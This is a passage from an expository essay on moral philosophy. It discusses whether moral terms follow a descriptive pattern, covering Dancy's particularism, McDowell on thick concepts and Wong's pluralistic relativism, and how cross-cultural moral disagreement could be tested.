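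The argument makes it hard to believe that people use "right" without any pattern. A person's brain is finite, so some finite process produces her verdicts, and that process must be similar enough to other people's for them to agree on most new cases. But it could be far too complicated to state as a principle. And because it is a process for using a word, if everyone in her community made the same moral mistake, she would learn the mistake as part of the pattern.

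Moral realism does not obviously require moral properties to follow a descriptive pattern. According to *Naturalism and Normativity*, Jackson himself accepts that moral properties could be identical with descriptive ones even if describing them took an infinite list with no pattern. Such a property could be real, but no invariance test on descriptive features would find it.

### Learning without a shared feature

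Dancy replied in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999) that we can learn moral concepts from examples even if the examples don't share a similarity that only a generalist could accept. He appealed to the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's theory of prototypes. People learn the word "bird" from typical properties such as wings, feathers and flight. A penguin can't fly, but it has enough of the other properties to count. Similarly, we could learn which properties are typical of right acts and apply the word "right" to any act that has enough of them.

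But "enough of these properties" is a rule. If each typical property had a fixed weight, we could define a score and a cutoff, and every right act would score above it. To avoid principles, Dancy has to say that the weights also change with context in a way no finite rule covers, and the example of birds doesn't support that. Birds also share a common ancestor, but children can learn the word "bird" without knowing this. So people can learn from prototypes even when there is a hidden pattern.

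Dancy also compares what a person learns from moral experience with knowing the word "and", which joins two claims in some sentences but does something else in "And what do you think you are doing?" A competent speaker understands a range of uses without reducing them to one. In the same way, a teenager who sees that tact mattered in one situation learns that it might matter in the next, not that it must, and that he should look out for it.

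This is a plausible account of how careful people think, but it supports only a weak kind of projection. McKeever and Ridge argue that if a wise person can judge reliably in a wide range of new circumstances, there must be a limited number of considerations that vary in regular ways. Uri Leibowitz instead treats moral wisdom as a skill that works in a wide range of circumstances but can fail in utterly novel ones. Trained networks often fail in this way too, so success in familiar circumstances does not show that a person or network has learned an exceptionless rule. In *Shapelessness and predication*, Tsu concludes that Jackson, Pettit and Smith have given no compelling argument that a descriptive pattern exists.

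Some particularists accept generalisations with exceptions. Margaret Little and Mark Lance suggest that lying is wrong under privileged conditions, which do not include a game where bluffing is part of the fun. This is close to Woodward's view that a relation can explain something even if it holds only within limits. A researcher who agreed with them would respond to an exception by looking for those limits rather than immediately discarding lying as a feature.

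### McDowell: a pattern for insiders

The philosopher John McDowell suggests that the pattern may exist but be visible only to people who share a certain way of valuing things, or can at least understand it from the inside. His argument concerns what philosophers call thick concepts, such as "courageous" and "cruel", which seem both to describe and to evaluate. McDowell attacks the view, which Croom explains in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein’s Rule-Following Considerations*, that we can separate a thick concept into a description and an attitude, so someone could learn which acts it applies to without making any evaluation.

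Suppose an anthropologist tries to learn a community's word for courage by recording how people use it. They apply it to a hunter who faces a lion, a widow who refuses to remarry and a man who admits that he was wrong. McDowell doubts that she could predict the next use without understanding what the community admires in these people, because the acts may have nothing in common that she could describe in neutral terms. He draws on Wittgenstein's discussion of rule-following. A written rule does not settle by itself how to continue a series or use a word in a new case, since we also have to apply the rule. One continuation seems natural to us partly because of the outlook and training we share with others.

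This answers Jackson, Pettit and Smith without denying that learners notice a pattern. A child who learns the word "courageous" might pick up what courageous acts have in common, and there might be no good way to describe it except to say that the acts are courageous. Many ordinary words work like this. Chairs exist, even though a physicist who described every object only by its mass and position would struggle to distinguish them from other things.

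The argument is weaker as a defence of particularism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two claims. The weaker claim is that the meaning of "courageous" includes no pattern that we can state in neutral terms. Someone might still list courageous acts and discover such a pattern, as biologists discovered what birds have in common. The stronger claim is that there is no such pattern to discover, which nobody can establish just by thinking about the meaning of a word. If outsiders with only neutral descriptions learned to predict new uses of the word as well as insiders do, that would count against the stronger claim. Their failure would be harder to interpret, because they might have seen too few examples.

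McDowell's suggestion also creates a problem for testing invariance. A tester who describes acts in neutral terms may miss the pattern. If she describes them as cruel or dishonest, she may find stable disapproval only because those words already express disapproval, as "theft" did in the ethnographies that Curry and colleagues coded. Crisp thinks it distorts the meaning of "dishonest" to suppose that dishonesty could count in an act's favour. If he is right, the invariance of dishonesty reflects the meaning of the word, and we still have to discover which acts are dishonest.

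### When societies disagree

So far the context has varied within one morality. When whole societies judge differently, a moral realist can explain the difference in several ways while holding that the moral truth is the same everywhere. Suppose people in one village strongly condemn a man who takes water from his neighbour's well without asking, and people in another village hardly mind.

- **Different circumstances.** The first village may be in a desert, where a missing bucket of water can do serious harm. The villagers could then agree that it is wrong to take what others badly need.
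- **Different factual beliefs.** People in the first village may believe that a stranger's bucket spreads disease.
- **Error.** The people who set the moral tone in the first village may own all the wells and benefit from a strict rule.

A researcher can test each explanation by varying one factor. She can ask both villages about the same act in a place with plenty of water, tell both of them whether buckets spread disease, and compare well-owners with people who have nothing to gain. If the disagreement shrinks in one of these tests, she has evidence for the corresponding explanation. But the realist has to identify a source of error in advance, because if he calls any remaining disagreement an error, no result could count against him.

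Few cross-cultural findings have gone through all these checks. For example, intention mattered much less in Yasawa than in Los Angeles, but the two groups may have imagined different circumstances when they heard the same story.

A relativist says even if both villages knew all the facts and judged the same act without bias, they could still disagree and both be right. On a simple version of relativism, an act is wrong in a society if that society's code forbids it. It is then hard to see how a society could be wrong about its own morality, since someone who opposed slavery in a society that accepted it would be mistaken by definition.

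David Wong avoids this result in *Natural Moralities* (2006). He thinks moralities have functions, including helping people cooperate and giving individuals worthwhile lives to aim for. Human nature limits which moralities can serve these functions. Any adequate one needs some norm of reciprocity, for example, and must be justifiable to the people it governs without falsehoods. A code that lets lords take whatever they like because peasants supposedly feel no pain is therefore a bad morality, even where everyone accepts it. But Wong thinks more than one morality meets the requirements, and that no further truth makes one of these the correct one.

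Suppose a woman's parents need care, and she is offered a job she has always wanted in a distant city. She ought to stay in a society that gives most weight to family and community, but she may go in one that gives most weight to individual rights. People in both societies count her parents' need as a reason to stay and her own plans as a reason to go, but they weigh these reasons differently. On Wong's view, both verdicts can be true. Each feature would count in the same direction across adequate moralities, but its strength would vary. The trolley experiments similarly found a shared order of cases with different levels of approval, though a realist could explain those results by circumstances or error.

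People who have lived long in both societies would be the most useful witnesses. If they usually came to favour the same way of weighing family against freedom, whichever society they grew up in, that would be some evidence for the realist, though limited, because they might share a disposition that doesn't detect any moral fact. Wong expects many people who understand both ways of life to feel what he calls moral ambivalence, and to become less sure that their own is uniquely right. If people who had lived in both societies remained divided about the woman's choice but agreed in rejecting the lords' code, that would fit his view better than simple relativism or a realism on which careful people converge.

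A realist could still accept that result by adding an interaction. He could say that everyone ought to follow their own society's morality as long as that morality is adequate. This principle is the same in all societies, although what it requires of the woman depends on where she lives. The realist and Wong would then give her the same advice in each country. They would disagree about whether the principle would still be true if nobody had any attitude that supported it, and surveying people's moral judgements can't settle that.
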